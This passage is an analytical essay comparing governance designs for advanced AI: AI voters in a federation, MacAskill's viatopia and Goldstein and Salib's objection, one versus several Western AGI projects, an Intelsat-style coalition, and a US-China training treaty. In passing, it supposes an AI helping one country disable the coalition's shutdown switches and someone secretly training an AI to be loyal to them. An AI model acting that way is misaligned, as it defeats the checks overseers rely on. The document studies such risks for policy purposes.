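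The argument works well for clean water but is much weaker for moral correction. A large electorate makes leaders look after voters, but hens can't vote, so their welfare counts only if enough voters care about it. A federation's leader might also be chosen by a small electorate. If the governments of ten planets chose the leader, six would be enough to win, and the leader might find it easier to do favours for those six than to help everyone.

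Elections can also make promises believable. When the poor are close to revolt, the rich may offer to share their wealth, but everybody knows they could withdraw it once the danger had passed. Giving the poor a vote makes the promise much harder to break. A federation could likewise reassure its weaker members by giving them votes that the stronger ones could not easily take back.

A federation's greatest difficulty is with races for weapons and space settlement. It can leave schools and farms to the local level, where a bad rule does limited harm and people can see a different one nearby. But weapons and space settlement need rules that reach everybody, and Goldstein and Salib want the widest levels of government to be the weakest. The widest level could have very few rules and enforce them strictly, but then somebody would need the power to inspect and punish any member, which would recreate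 UniGov. If members can secede instead, a planet that wants a forbidden weapon can leave before acquiring it.

Artificial minds would cause problems for the elections too. Goldstein and Salib point out that people could make AI voters cheaply and give them almost any political preferences. If every AI had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could decide the election. They suggest denying the vote to AIs built to do a particular person's bidding, limiting AIs' total share of the vote, or limiting how fast they reproduce. These restrictions might save democracy, but they might also be a mistake if AIs turn out to deserve equal treatment. The decision to lift them would then rest with voters whose power depends on keeping them.

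### Viatopia and the objection to aiming at it

Comparing these designs requires guessing what a good society will need in the distant future. William MacAskill thinks people should aim for something more modest, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) calls viatopia. It is an intermediate stage in which society is "on track for a near-best future" even if nobody yet knows what that future will be. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still see that a good education will help.

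MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which aims at an ideal final society. Most past utopias look dreadful today, and he expects the same to happen to any that people design now. He also contrasts it with protopianism, the futurist Kevin Kelly's term for solving the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks protopianism gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. For example, it doesn't tell people whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer.

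MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia might include starts with things that are useful for almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war. A viatopia should also keep many futures possible and help better arguments win over time. The long reflection is one version, but there could be others, and the definition allows either one authority or many. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), he compares the idea to the convention that wrote the American constitution, which fixed a process for making decisions and left most of them open.

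The list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the viatopian structures. That stability makes it harder to keep options open. The American constitution had a procedure for amendments, and it still took a civil war to remove slavery. If people make a decision process too hard to change, they cannot correct mistakes in the process itself.

Goldstein and Salib object to the idea of a target. MacAskill's formal definition counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guarantee of the best feasible future. They imagine a choice between two strategies. In one, a small group with good morals seizes power and ends democracy, with a 20 percent chance of producing a society worth 50 percent of the best possible value. The other preserves markets and democracy and is certain to produce a society worth 45 percent. The seizure of power is worth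 0.2 × 50, or 10 percent, on average, so the liberal strategy is much better, but only the seizure of power could reach the threshold for viatopia.

The calculation assumes that a failed seizure of power is worth nothing. If failure still left a society worth *f* percent, the illiberal strategy would be worth 10 + 0.8*f*, which is more than 45 only if *f* is above 43.75. A failed coup would have to leave the world almost as well off as if nobody had tried it, so the conclusion still holds. Goldstein and Salib also consider a case where the liberal strategy is certain to bring only 15 percent. The illiberal strategy would then be better on average if failure left a society worth more than 6.25 percent, so the choice depends much more on what happens when the coup fails.

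This is a strong objection to treating viatopia as a threshold that people should cross whatever they must sacrifice. It is weaker against MacAskill, because his definition does not require people to maximise their chance of crossing it. Someone can use the list to compare societies and still choose whatever has the highest expected value. But the threshold then adds little to the choice, and Goldstein and Salib are right that knowing the destination is not enough to know which institutions to trust on the way.

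### One Western AI project or several

If advanced AI could give its first builder a decisive strategic advantage, the number of projects building it might determine the world order before anyone had agreed on a constitution. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared having one Western project with having several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

A single project would have no Western competitors to race against. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because government regulation could also restrain several companies, and teams within one project might still compete. Rivals can also push one another to be safer by looking for faults in each other's systems and publishing safety research to appear more responsible.

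Merging the West's AI projects could either lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling all the West's computing power might lengthen it and leave time for a pause just before superintelligence. But a merged project might be slow and bureaucratic, and China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

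It is also uncertain whether a single project would make theft of a model's weights more or less likely. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who got them could run a copy. A single project would have fewer systems for spies to break into and more money to protect them, but it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign governments would try harder to break in.

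Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that one project would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice wrongdoing, such as someone secretly training the AI to be loyal to them. Without competitors, the project also wouldn't have to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI and be less able to resist. A law could require the project to share access and accept oversight, but once it had enormous power, it might ignore the law. Competing companies have a more dependable incentive to share access, because they have to keep selling to survive.

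They conclude that it is "very unclear" whether merging the projects would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. The case against merging seems stronger than their caution suggests when the goal is to correct moral mistakes. Several projects can give their models different values, and users can compare the answers. With one project, an error in the values it taught its AI would reach everyone who used it. But this advantage disappears if the race between projects ends in disaster or one project wins outright.

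### A coalition of democracies

MacAskill has since designed a project that several countries would own. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that launched and ran communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. Members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project.

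| Owners | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founding members together | 15% |
| Countries that agree not to train frontier models | 10% |
| Other countries, companies and individuals that buy in | 23% |

Only countries can vote, and their votes are in proportion to their shares. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding members, so any four founders could block such a decision.

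The rule about founders is the important one. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and their shares were not counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. It could then meet the two-thirds voting requirement on its own, and only the other founders' separate veto would restrain it.

The design backs that veto with hardware. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so nobody could use them without the consent of six. These are outside checks on the strongest member, which UniGov's communities never had. They could fail if the AI helped one country disable the switches, and a founder could threaten a shutdown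 to win an unrelated concession.

MacAskill told Wiblin that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian while it develops superintelligence, but that five are unlikely to all do so. If each has an independent 20 percent chance, the chance that all five become authoritarian is about 1 in 3,000. If there is also a 5 percent chance that the technology undermines democracy in all five, the risk rises to at least 5 percent. The proposed voting rules also give the United States far more power than the other members, so if it became authoritarian, it would control ordinary decisions even if every other member remained a democracy.

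He also expects the members to protect one another's democracies while they negotiate. Each would want the AI's constitution to forbid it from helping a leader, such as an American president, seize power at home. This seems plausible, because a government that worries about its partners has a selfish reason to insist on such a rule.

The coalition would leave out most of humanity. Forethought's note on AGI and world government defends this partly by comparing increases in the number of people represented. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million people multiplies that number by a hundred million, while moving from a few hundred million to all eight billion multiplies it by only ten or so. The note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most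 likely to join.

The coalition is less varied than it looks from its number of members. Its nine founders are rich allies that trade, study and argue with one another, so they probably share many of their blind spots. All of them have factory farms, for example. The note admits that most beings who matter morally, including animals, digital minds and future people, would have no representatives under a global democracy either. That is true, but some of the excluded countries might notice a mistake that all nine founders had missed.

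MacAskill calls the conflict between this plan and his wish to spread power a "huge tension". He told Wiblin that he was trying to design the best version of such a project, and that the likely alternative was a project controlled by the United States alone, which he finds more worrying. The coalition would clearly be better at correcting mistakes than a project run by the United States alone, but MacAskill himself is unsure whether it would be better than several well-regulated companies.

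Countries that stayed outside could still benefit if they stopped training frontier models. They would get cheap access to AI, some of the shares and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade, as presumably would any member that left. The promise about sovereignty has the usual commitment problem, because a project with a decisive lead could break it with impunity. China might therefore keep racing, in which case the coalition would have ended only the race among its own members.

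The draft treaty is temporary, and its members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Countries have kept this kind of promise before. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Intelsat's members began to renegotiate their interim terms in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. Intelsat later faced competition from national and regional satellites and from fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

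That competition could develop because Intelsat had no power to stop it. The AI project would ban its competitors from the start, and five years may be a very long time if its models improve as quickly as MacAskill expects. By the time the members renegotiated, whoever controlled the AI might not need to agree to anything. The switches and divided weights would therefore have to keep working until then, because the deadline alone would not force a powerful member to give anything up.

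Governments could also try to avoid any such project for now. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while people kept using today's safer systems. Verification is central to the plan because the parties do not trust one another. If the agreement worked, it would stop the race without giving anyone a superintelligence to rule with, and each country would keep its own laws and values. It would also be easier to undo than a joint project, because a country could leave and start training again. This is the plan's main weakness too, since the other countries would have to notice in time and be willing to act.
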